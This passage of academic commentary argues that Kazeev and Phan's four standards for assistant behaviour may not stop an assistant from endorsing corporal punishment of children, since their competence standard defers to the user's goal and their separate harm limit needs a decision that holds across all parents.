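A more awkward problem is that Kazeev and Phan's four standards don't clearly stop an assistant from endorsing violent discipline of children, one of their own examples. They note that about 80 percent of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience it in a given month, and argue that an assistant fitted to local majorities would end up endorsing it. Hitting a child at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, and a parent can accept the evidence of harm and still believe the punishment is justified. The competence standard doesn't exclude it, since Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts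 as success. Their separate limit on lawful but harmful outputs would have to rule it out. To apply that limit, somebody must decide what counts as harm to a child who has no access to the parent's settings, and the decision has to hold for every parent who uses the assistant.
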